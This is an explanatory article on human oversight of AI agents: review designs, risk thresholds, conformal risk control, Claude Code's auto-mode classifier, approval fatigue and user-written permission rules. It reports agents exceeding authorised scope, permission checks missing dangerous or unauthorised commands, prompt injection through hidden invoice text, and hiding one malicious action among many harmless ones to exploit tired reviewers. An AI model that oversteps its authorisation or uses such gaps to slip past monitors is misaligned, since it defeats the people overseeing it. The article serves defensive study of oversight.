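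OpenAI's products seem to have moved away from relying on the user to watch. ChatGPT agent kept a watch mode, and OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a similar pause on certain sensitive sites in its Atlas browser. The newer cloud browser keeps working after the user has closed the computer, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. This is probably sensible, given how little even experienced developers watch, but users then have to catch more problems when they are asked to confirm.

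### Reviewing what the agent has produced

A person reviewing a draft can see the complete output before it has any effect, which is rarely possible with an agent's actions. The clinic's nurse can change any word of a reply before the patient sees it. But she can't tell from the draft alone what the model left out, such as a rash the patient mentioned in the last line of a long message. To catch that, she has to read the message too. Reviewing a draft took one to three minutes in the clinic example, and one minute probably leaves no time to read the message.

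The developers also did much of their reviewing on drafts, since they could check code before releasing it. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how the code worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Several found the agent's code harder to understand than their own. One developer spent a long time working out where to make a change as small as a font size. Asking the agent for a correction created more work, because it might also change other parts of the code, so the developer had to read everything again. A nurse who asks for a new draft instead of editing the old one has the same problem.

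To save time, developers skimmed the changes or accepted code because it passed its tests. Tests help only as far as they cover what the code should do. Some developers trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another had more confidence in an answer when two different agents gave it, although Zhu and Cai caution that systems with the same training data or sources can share errors. The Microsoft researchers regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair, but the developer who released the Go feature made the final decision with a limited understanding of the code.

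Reviewing a finished batch is quicker per item and reveals problems that can't be seen in single items, such as the same invoice paid twice. The accounts employee might check a day's 50 payments in 15 minutes. But the money has already gone by then, so she can only undo the payments the bank will reverse and change what the agent does tomorrow. This makes batch review better suited to filing than to payments. It tends to fail because people skim, particularly if the last 30 lists contained nothing wrong.

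An appeal comes last, and the person affected has to start it. Whoever hears the appeal can overturn a decision and sometimes compensate for it, but can't give back the weeks a patient spent without a medicine. The appeal may bring out facts the system never had, such as the patient's reason for asking for a repeat prescription early. Appeals miss the patients who didn't complain, perhaps because they didn't know they could. Zhu and Cai argue that people affected by an agent, who may never have agreed to its use, need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy. Each case may take an hour of staff time, and the appeal only delays the same answer if the person hearing it just rereads the model's summary.

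### How organisations combine these points

*Beyond the Principle* (Ozturk and Hartzel, 2026) identifies three recurring arrangements in the use of generative AI at eight organisations, some in regulated fields. In "AI Recommendation", end users check the system's output, much as the clinic's staff check drafts. In "AI-Supported Work", people do the core of the work and the AI contributes at set checkpoints. The clinic's version would have nurses write the replies and a model look for missing information. In "AI-Led Workflows", the AI carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at gates and handle exceptions, as with the invoice agent.

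Ozturk and Hartzel link six characteristics of a task to the arrangement that organisations considered workable. Their framework explains why uniform oversight fails. The clinic, for example, could check drafts for routine questions and have nurses themselves write the replies about serious symptoms. But an arrangement that managers consider workable doesn't necessarily reduce harm.

### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

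Nobody can approve every step of a long task. Many developers and policy frameworks therefore favour graduated autonomy, in which people step in at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. The agent starts with little freedom, and the organisation removes some of the approvals as the agent's record improves. The accounts employee, for example, could eventually stop approving the monthly phone bill.

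Whether a good record justifies removing an approval depends on which cases the record includes. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 invoices without a mistake. That is good evidence about ordinary invoices, because an agent that got one in 300 wrong would have a clean run that long less than 4% of the time. Now suppose one invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent. The chance that 1,000 invoices include no fraud is about 61% (0.9995 to the power of 1,000), so an agent that pays every fraudulent invoice it receives would have a perfect record more often than not.

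Waiting longer adds evidence only slowly. To show with 95% confidence that the agent misses fewer than one fraud in ten, the company would have to see it catch about 30 frauds in a row. At 50 invoices a day, that many would take 1,200 working days to arrive, or nearly five years, and the company would probably have changed the model by then. The record may also make the agent look more accurate than it is, because a wrong payment counts as a success if the employee approved it and nobody noticed.

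Graduated autonomy can still work if the company relaxes approval only for the kinds of case already in the agent's record. It could stop requiring approval for small payments to long-standing suppliers whose bank details haven't changed, but still require it for first payments to new suppliers. It could also test the agent with invented frauds instead of waiting for real ones.

### Two placements for the invoice agent

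The company could have the employee approve a plan each morning. The agent would list the 50 invoices it intends to pay, with the supplier, amount and order number, and carry out the plan once she approves it. Reviewing the list would take her about 13 minutes, at 15 seconds a line. Alternatively, the agent could stop before each payment and show her the invoice, the amount and the receiving account beside the one on file, which would take about 50 minutes spread over the day. In both designs, the agent files documents and sends email without approval. The table compares what she could stop in each design.

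| What goes wrong | Approving the morning plan | Approving each payment |
|---|---|---|
| The same invoice arrives twice under different numbers | Yes, because the two lines appear in one list | Unlikely, because the requests may come hours apart |
| The plan includes a supplier with whom the company is in dispute | Yes, if she knows about the dispute | Yes, if she knows about the dispute |
| The agent enters the wrong account number | No, because the error comes after her approval | Yes, because she can compare the two accounts |
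| Text hidden in an invoice leads the agent to add a payment | No, unless software blocks payments outside the plan | Yes, because the extra payment needs her approval |
| The agent promises a supplier early payment by email | No | No |

Approving each payment is the better of the two designs for this company, because a duplicate payment to a genuine supplier is usually easier to recover than money sent to a stranger's account. Having a program look for duplicates would also be sensible.

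A third design would catch more mistakes. The agent could prepare all the payments but hold them until four o'clock, when the employee approves a finished list with the exact accounts and amounts. She would see the duplicates together and the wrong account number before any money moved. However, payments would be delayed by some hours, and one careless click would release 50 of them at once. This design would still not stop the promise of early payment, because she never sees that email. The company would have to guard against that before the agent starts, for example by allowing the agent to send suppliers only fixed acknowledgements.

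## Setting the threshold for asking a person

The accounts employee can approve all 50 payments a day, but the clinic may not have enough staff to check all 400 drafts properly. If so, it needs a way to choose which drafts a nurse should check. One method is to estimate the risk of each draft and ask a person only when the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold shouldn't override the earlier sorting. If the law or the clinic's own rules require a person to decide on every dose change, a person must still decide on those with low risk scores.

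### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose an output has a probability p of being harmful, and the harm would cause a loss of L. If the system goes ahead without asking a person, the expected loss is pL.

If the system asks, the review costs c in staff time and delay. The reviewer stops a share d of harmful outputs (the catch rate), so an expected loss of p(1 − d)L remains. The reviewer also stops a share f of good outputs (the wrongful refusal rate). Each of those refusals costs R, for example because a patient waits another day for an answer. Asking is therefore cheaper when

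pL > c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fR.

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides gives the asking rule:

**p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·R**

The left side is the average harm that a review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. Solving for p gives a threshold of (c + fR) / (dL + fR), which reduces to c / (dL) if the reviewer never refuses a good output.

If a harmful output causes a loss of $5,000, a review costs $3, and the reviewer catches half of the harmful outputs without refusing any good ones, the system should ask when the chance of harm exceeds 0.12%. If she catches only a tenth, the threshold rises to 0.6% because each $3 review prevents less harm, not because the outputs are safer. Wrongful refusals also raise the threshold, from 0.12% to about 0.2% if a reviewer who catches half of the harmful outputs refuses 5% of the good ones at a cost of $40 each.

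| Loss if harmful | Threshold if the reviewer catches 50% | Threshold if the reviewer catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 12% | 60% |
| $500 | 1.2% | 6% |
| $5,000 | 0.12% | 0.6% |

Any threshold for asking a person implies a price for the harm, even if a clinic objects that it can't put a price on a patient taking a double dose. If a review costs $3 and catches half of the errors, a clinic that asks for one only when the chance of harm is above 1% is treating the harm as if it cost $600.

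The rule only compares asking a person with going ahead, so an output below the threshold can still be too risky to release. Suppose an action has a 0.5% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, and the reviewer catches 10% of errors. Under the rule, the system wouldn't ask her, but the expected loss from going ahead is $25. If blocking the action would cost only $10, the system should block it.

### How well the signals estimate risk

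Nobody knows the true chance of harm for a particular draft, so the system has to rely on signals.

The simplest way to decide when to ask a person is to use a fixed rule, such as asking whenever a draft mentions a dose. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing checkpoints for human review into a specification that software outside the agent enforces. Rules are predictable, but one that looks for "mg" misses "take two tonight instead of one". *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested hand-written rules on an agent that operates a phone, and the rules intervened wrongly in 46% of safe cases. The agent also did more harm with the rules than without them. It is hard to explain how rules that only hold actions back could increase harm, so the result is weak evidence about rules in general.

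A second model can instead read each proposed action and give it a risk score. Feng and colleagues trained one. On a public set of phone tasks, their system flagged 76% of the unsafe cases, while an off-the-shelf model acting as a critic flagged 29%. However, it also flagged 54% of the safe cases, compared with the critic's 10%, so part of its advantage came from flagging more cases overall.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model score 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be difficult. The model could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly every safe one as well, and a stronger model did only slightly better. Reviewers could also disagree about which actions were safe. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45.

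Disagreement between a model's answers to the same question is also a useful warning. If a model gives three different doses for the same message, at least two are probably wrong. But agreement is much weaker evidence of safety, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

Even different models share mistakes. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to predict whether attempts at 100 coding tasks would succeed. The models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were correct. When told to look for problems, they agreed on 44%, and 38% of those predictions were correct. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions about financial documents, although the correlation fell by half under revised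 grading. Repeated answers from a single model probably share even more errors.

A model's stated confidence is very easy to collect, but its reliability varies widely. In Sánchez's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence in answers that were right about 82% of the time, while the confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its real accuracy. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence. A clinic that sent answers to a person only when confidence was below 90% would have caught none of the 21 wrong ones. The study has only 41 questions, and its grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the real gap between confidence and accuracy may be smaller.

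ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared stated confidence with results for 15 slightly older models on multiple-choice questions. Two models did about as well as a human volunteer. Five did worse than someone who guesses at random among the four options and honestly reports 25% confidence.

Agents seem to be worse at judging a whole task. After reviewing finished code, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study predicted success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, when the real rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. A company could correct for this if the models were reliably more confident about their successes than their failures, but given one of each, a model rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Rescaling one model's estimates made them accurate on average but couldn't make them any better at picking out failures. Training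 may do more, as *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after training, most of a model's errors came with low confidence.

Finally, the agent can ask for clarification itself. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five pieces of necessary information from each task, or made them vague, and let agents ask a simulated colleague questions. On database tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 91% of the time with full information and 39% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps.

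Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran newer models 20,160 times, mostly on tasks with unclear or missing information. When the instructions were unclear about what the agent was allowed to do, it finished almost as many tasks as before, but its compliance with the intended limits fell by 73 percentage points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would not have prevented most of these violations. This makes sense, because an agent may get stuck if it doesn't know which file to use, but it can finish a task without knowing about a spending limit.

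Trinh and colleagues showed with a smaller model that models can be trained to ask. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026), trained to judge when a question is worthwhile, asked a question in response to about 86% of vague instructions. Still, an agent's questions should only add to the reviews people do, and people shouldn't skip a review because the agent didn't ask anything.

On this evidence, the clinic should use fixed rules for topics where an error could be severe and a risk score to rank the other drafts. It should also test the score on its own past messages, since none of these results come from a clinic.

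### How many requests a person can handle

The asking rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but that rate probably falls as requests increase. A reviewer with more requests has less time for each and gets tired. She may also get used to approving, since most of the extra requests are harmless.

Turan's model puts numbers on this. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, C. Each review after that lowers her catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. For the nth review, the catch rate is

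d(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this formula to the 125 scored actions and varied the share sent to her.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
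|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from modelling on scored data, not from trials with people. Turan alone labelled the actions, and a formula simulates the reviewer. As Turan acknowledges, the finding that asking about everything is worse than asking about less follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires. The model also optimistically assumes that she makes no mistakes when fresh, and it doesn't let her recover during breaks. Its numbers therefore can't show how many requests a real nurse can handle. The clinic would have to measure that, as researchers have begun to do in experiments on approving agents' actions.

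An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent only 26% never let it through until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Some evidence suggests that real experts get worse during a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Under the asking rule, this means the wrongful refusal rate rose from about 17% to 28%, which is separate from any change in the catch rate. A tired nurse might therefore reject more good drafts as well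 as miss more bad ones.

If each request makes the reviewer slightly worse at checking the others, it costs more than c. Suppose a nurse checks 30 drafts, each with a 2% chance of causing a $5,000 harm, and one more request would lower her catch rate by one percentage point. The 30 drafts carry $3,000 of expected harm, so the extra request costs $30 in missed errors plus $3 for her time. At a 50% catch rate, this raises the threshold for making the request from 0.12% to about 1.3%.

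Time sets a firmer limit. If the clinic has 60 minutes a day for checking and a full check takes two minutes, a nurse can check 30 of the 400 drafts. The clinic should rank the drafts by p·d·L, not by risk alone, and check the top 30, where a review prevents the most harm. A draft with a small chance of a fatal error may rank above one that probably has the wrong opening hours.

The nurse could instead skim every draft for nine seconds. Suppose four of the 400 are dangerous, and she catches half of the dangerous drafts she checks fully but only 5% of those she skims. Skimming everything catches an average of 0.2 dangerous drafts a day. If the risk score puts three of the four in the top 30, fully checking those 30 catches 1.5. But if the score is no better than chance, the top 30 will contain only 0.3 dangerous drafts on average, and she will catch 0.15. Fully checking a few drafts is therefore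 worthwhile only if the score is good enough at picking out the dangerous ones.

The clinic can also use the asking rule to tell when 60 minutes is too little. If the 31st draft has a 1% chance of causing $5,000 of harm and the nurse would catch half of such errors, a $3 check would prevent $25 of expected harm. The clinic should then pay for more checking or stop using the model for that kind of message.

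### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's risk alone ignores how well the person would handle the same case. Learning to defer is a training method that takes both into account. In the standard version that Mou and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. The developers collect past cases with the correct answer and the answer a human expert gave.
2. They train a model that can choose any of the possible answers or an extra option, "defer". Training raises the score of the correct answer in every case, but raises the score of "defer" only in cases the expert got right.
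3. In use, the model takes the option with the highest score. If that is "defer", the expert decides.

Ideally, the resulting system defers to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the model has a 70% chance of sorting a patient's message into the right queue and the nurse has a 60% chance, the model handles the message, even though 70% may look low. If the model has a 90% chance and the nurse has a 95% chance, the message goes to the nurse.

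This standard version treats all errors as equally bad and doesn't account for the nurse's time, so it would interrupt her for that small improvement even if a misplaced message did no harm. Turan cites later versions that treat some errors as worse than others and include workload limits.

Mou and colleagues adapted the method to experts who tire. Their system tracks the expert's recent accuracy and defers to her less when it drops. In tests with simulated experts, it did better than the standard version at classifying images, chest X-rays and hate speech. To use the system, a clinic would need to find out fairly quickly whether the nurse had been right, which often isn't possible.

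Learning to defer suits sorting messages better than writing replies, because it needs correct answers to train on. It also assumes that the expert will be as accurate in the future as in the past. A nurse who has just read a fluent draft may judge the case differently from one who starts with only the patient's message.

Retraining is a further obstacle when a company rents its language model from a supplier. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) argues that adapting a huge model to one human expert is then impractical. The paper presents a system that passes difficult questions to a person, and it assumes that the person is always right. That assumption makes things simpler, but it sets the catch rate at 100%, and a threshold based on that figure will be too low for a real nurse.

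### Conformal risk control

A clinic with a risk score still has to decide which score should trigger a check. Conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, chooses the threshold from past data. In the clinic it would work like this:

1. Staff label a set of past drafts as acceptable or harmful. The developers must not have used these drafts to build the risk score.
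2. The system gives each draft a risk score.
3. For each possible threshold, the clinic counts the harmful drafts that would have gone out without a check because they scored at or below it.
4. It picks the highest threshold at which (errors + 1) / (number of drafts + 1) is no more than the target rate.

With 999 labelled drafts and a target of 1%, the chosen threshold may let through at most 9 errors, since (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 1%. Ten errors would give 1.1%, so the clinic would have to choose a lower threshold and check more drafts.

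The formula adds one to the errors because it treats the next, unlabelled draft as if it were harmful and got through. Suppose the next draft resembles the old ones, so that the order in which the drafts arrived carries no information. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The next draft is then equally likely to be any of the 1,000 drafts in the combined set. At most 10 of those count as errors, so the chance that it is harmful and goes out unchecked is at most 1%. The method works with any score, but with a poor one the clinic must check far more drafts.

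*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the labelled data and the new case. A clinic with an unlucky set of 999 drafts could therefore end up with a threshold that lets through more than 1%. The 1% limit also isn't guaranteed for a particular patient, or for a small group such as people on blood thinners.

The 1% is a share of all drafts, including those that go to a nurse. If 300 of the 999 drafts fall below the threshold and 9 of those 300 are harmful, the method meets its target even though 3% of the unchecked drafts are harmful. Feng and colleagues use the same formula for phone agents. It divides by all proposed actions, including those held back, although they describe a 1% target as keeping harm to 1% of the actions the agent takes by itself.

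The guarantee also doesn't cover the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are harmful, 10 of them go out unchecked, and the other 40 go to a nurse who catches half. Another 20 then get through, so 30 harmful drafts go out, or 3% of all drafts.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied a version that limits the error rate among the unchecked outputs, which is closer to what a clinic would want. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the target is α, any such method must hold back at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of them, a minimum the clinic can calculate before it builds anything. With 5% of drafts wrong and a 1% target, the clinic must hold back at least 4%, or about 16 of its 400 drafts. With 10% wrong, it must hold back about 36 even with a perfect risk score, which is more than the 30 it has time to check.

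Feng and colleagues have extended the method to agents. In their system, an action whose score passes the threshold goes to another model, which asks the user to confirm the action, has the agent reconsider it, or aborts it.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that one threshold for a whole tool call can hide the errors that matter most. For example, hidden text in an invoice might change the receiving account and leave everything else correct. Fields such as recipients and accounts made up about 12% of the fields in their tests, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields could still allow violations in about 8% of these. They therefore set a separate threshold for each type of field, such as recipients, passwords and message text.

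Setting a separate threshold for each type of field takes more data. To certify a 1% limit, a company needs at least 99 labelled examples of each type, even if it finds no errors among them. Rahman and colleagues had 22 or fewer examples of passwords and other credentials, so they had to pool them with other high-risk fields. Limiting violations also made the agents much less useful. In one test with a 1% limit, violations among recipients stayed at or below 0.3%, but the agents scored only 9% to 15% on a measure of useful work.

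All these guarantees can fail once new cases stop resembling the labelled ones. A new model may make different errors, and new patients may ask about different medicines. Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another where the model was wrong more often than the target allowed. The error rate missed the target in 14 of 16 such cases. The guarantees may also not hold for steps within one agent's run, since an early mistake can affect everything after it. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) presents a method for deciding at each step whether a small model should hand over to a larger one, but claims no such guarantee because it hasn't checked that the steps are exchangeable.

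An adversary can break the condition by rewording a fraudulent invoice until it scores just below the threshold. Rahman and colleagues' method stayed within its limits in tests against several new attacks, but they claim a guarantee only for similar cases or after recalibration. A company that changes its agent's model should therefore label a new set of outputs and choose the threshold again, and it should send more cases to a person until it has done so.

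## Dividing approvals between people, standing rules and automatic checks

A person doesn't have to answer every request for approval. A standing rule can settle some requests in advance, as when the accounts employee forbids the agent from ever changing a supplier's bank details. An automatic check, which is a program or a second model, can allow or block others as they arrive.

Much of the evidence on how well each of these works comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used to require the user's approval before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second model approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Many users have handed over their approvals without deciding to, because, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in current versions start in auto mode unless someone has changed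 the setting.

### How auto mode answers a request

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Standing rules come first. A built-in list allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and users can add narrow rules of their own. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would let any command run.
2. The agent can edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review and undo those edits later.
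3. A model called a classifier judges everything else. It gives a quick yes or no, and reasons about the action at length only if the quick answer was to block it.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it into a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, since an attacker could hide instructions in them. But without this information, when the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the user meant that job.

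In tests that Anthropic published in March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, although with so few examples the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

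### Anthropic's test of human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the classifier with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it.

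According to Anthropic, the testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If a refusal from either had been enough to block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. People did worse on these commands than on the rest, perhaps because these had fewer obvious signs of harm.

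It also matters who makes the final decision. If the system had referred the 937 blocked commands to the testers, and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have stopped only 137. A warning that the classifier had flagged the command would presumably have made them more careful, but the study didn't test this.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

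Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure means little by itself, since a careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they pay attention when there is something to judge. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

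Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

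This comparison is weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have been riskier from the start. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower in that mode even if it prevented no harm.

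The experiment has limits too. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it had a commercial reason to favour. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a deleted folder would not have harmed them. Each saw a single, obviously dangerous command, so the result is weak evidence about subtler errors, such as a correct-looking payment to the wrong supplier. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked during the study.

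Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones that customers rely on) themselves. The study in which people caught so little doesn't contradict this advice, because it only measured people answering a long series of requests, which is a different task from sitting down to check one important change.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with no checks at all, so little of that result can be due to the classifier. Willison wants independent confirmation,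 and describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a tool that secretly steals data. A classifier could classify this as an ordinary setup step. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Limits that nobody stated

A command can be dangerous because of what it does, or only because the user didn't want it. Automatic checks seem much worse at catching the second kind. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks whose instructions deliberately left some limits unstated. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposes also deleting a colleague's files, and the check approves this.

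The three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. Claude Code's check did best, but it still approved 13 of 24. Using stronger models in the checks didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. On another set of tasks, Claude Code's check wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions with Opus 5.5, compared with 23 with the usual model.

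Most of these failures came from missing information rather than poor judgement. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the limit appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limit, such as "only files belonging to alex", the share of those actions that the checks missed fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checks also blocked fewer authorised actions. Codex still approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. A company that sets a limit should therefore have its checks block any action that breaches it.

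Yang and colleagues then ran the tasks again from the start with the limits included. In 384 runs, no agent proposed an unauthorised action, so the check had none to block. But the researchers took the sentences stating these limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, whereas a real user would have to think of them in advance.

### When users write their own rules

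*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether ordinary users write rules that protect them. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant attempted. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

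One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Design | Excess actions blocked | Average requests per person | Average time per person |
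|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model allows some and passes on the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person writes rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They differed significantly from the people who approved everything, but not from the group with automatic review once Yan corrects for multiple comparisons.

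Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled very little in advance. The "ask" rules sent 199 excess actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them (67%). Only 31 excess actions fell under a "never" rule, and 15 went ahead under "allow".

Choosing "ask" can't fully explain why the rule-writers blocked less, since the group that blocked the most was asked about every action and approved only 40% of the excess ones. If the rule-writers had approved 40% of their 199 requests, they would have blocked about 61% of the excess, about the same as the other group. Their rules removed some requests they would have refused anyway, which raises the approval rate for the rest. But 60% of all the rule-writers' excess actions went ahead, so this effect can't explain the whole difference. People who have just written rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk,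 though Yan's experiment can't show whether this happened.

The automatic review stopped only 53.9% of the excess actions because the participants approved the rest. The model had flagged all seven excess actions for them to review, along with three that the tasks required. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the excess, but it would also have blocked the three necessary actions.

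An excess action isn't always harmful, and a person may legitimately want it. Most participants let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, which seems sensible. Of the 31 rule-writers asked whether it could post publicly that they were travelling, 15 agreed, which is harder to defend. Participants had nothing real at stake, and Yan added some people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the results were similar without them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling strongly in control, so an organisation can't judge how well it is protected by asking users whether they feel in charge.

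People refused far more in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of 18 everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers read computer commands while coding. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but the gap is a good reason not to treat 13.6% as a general figure for human oversight.

### When people and AI do better together

Researchers were studying whether people improve on AI decisions well before agents began asking for approval. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small and 0.5 medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI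 alone, whichever performed better (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). In one study, the AI was right 73% of the time when identifying fake hotel reviews, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The AI was also right 73% of the time when identifying birds, but people managed 81% alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

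Approving commands looks more like the hotel reviews, since the classifier did far better than the testers. But in over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and so could overrule a correct answer. If a command needs approval from both the person and the check, adding the person can't let more dangerous commands through, as long as the check stays the same. The only drawbacks are that the person may block more good commands and that approval takes more time.

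Most of those experiments used older systems that made predictions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. But the gap reappeared with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations again did better than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, combinations did worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Some experiments found the opposite, such as *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o, by now an old model, did better than the model did alone.

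Dividing the work may help more than having a person check all of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI together did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the divided tasks may have been easier. But it fits Yang and colleagues' results, in which knowing the limits made a person's checks much more accurate.

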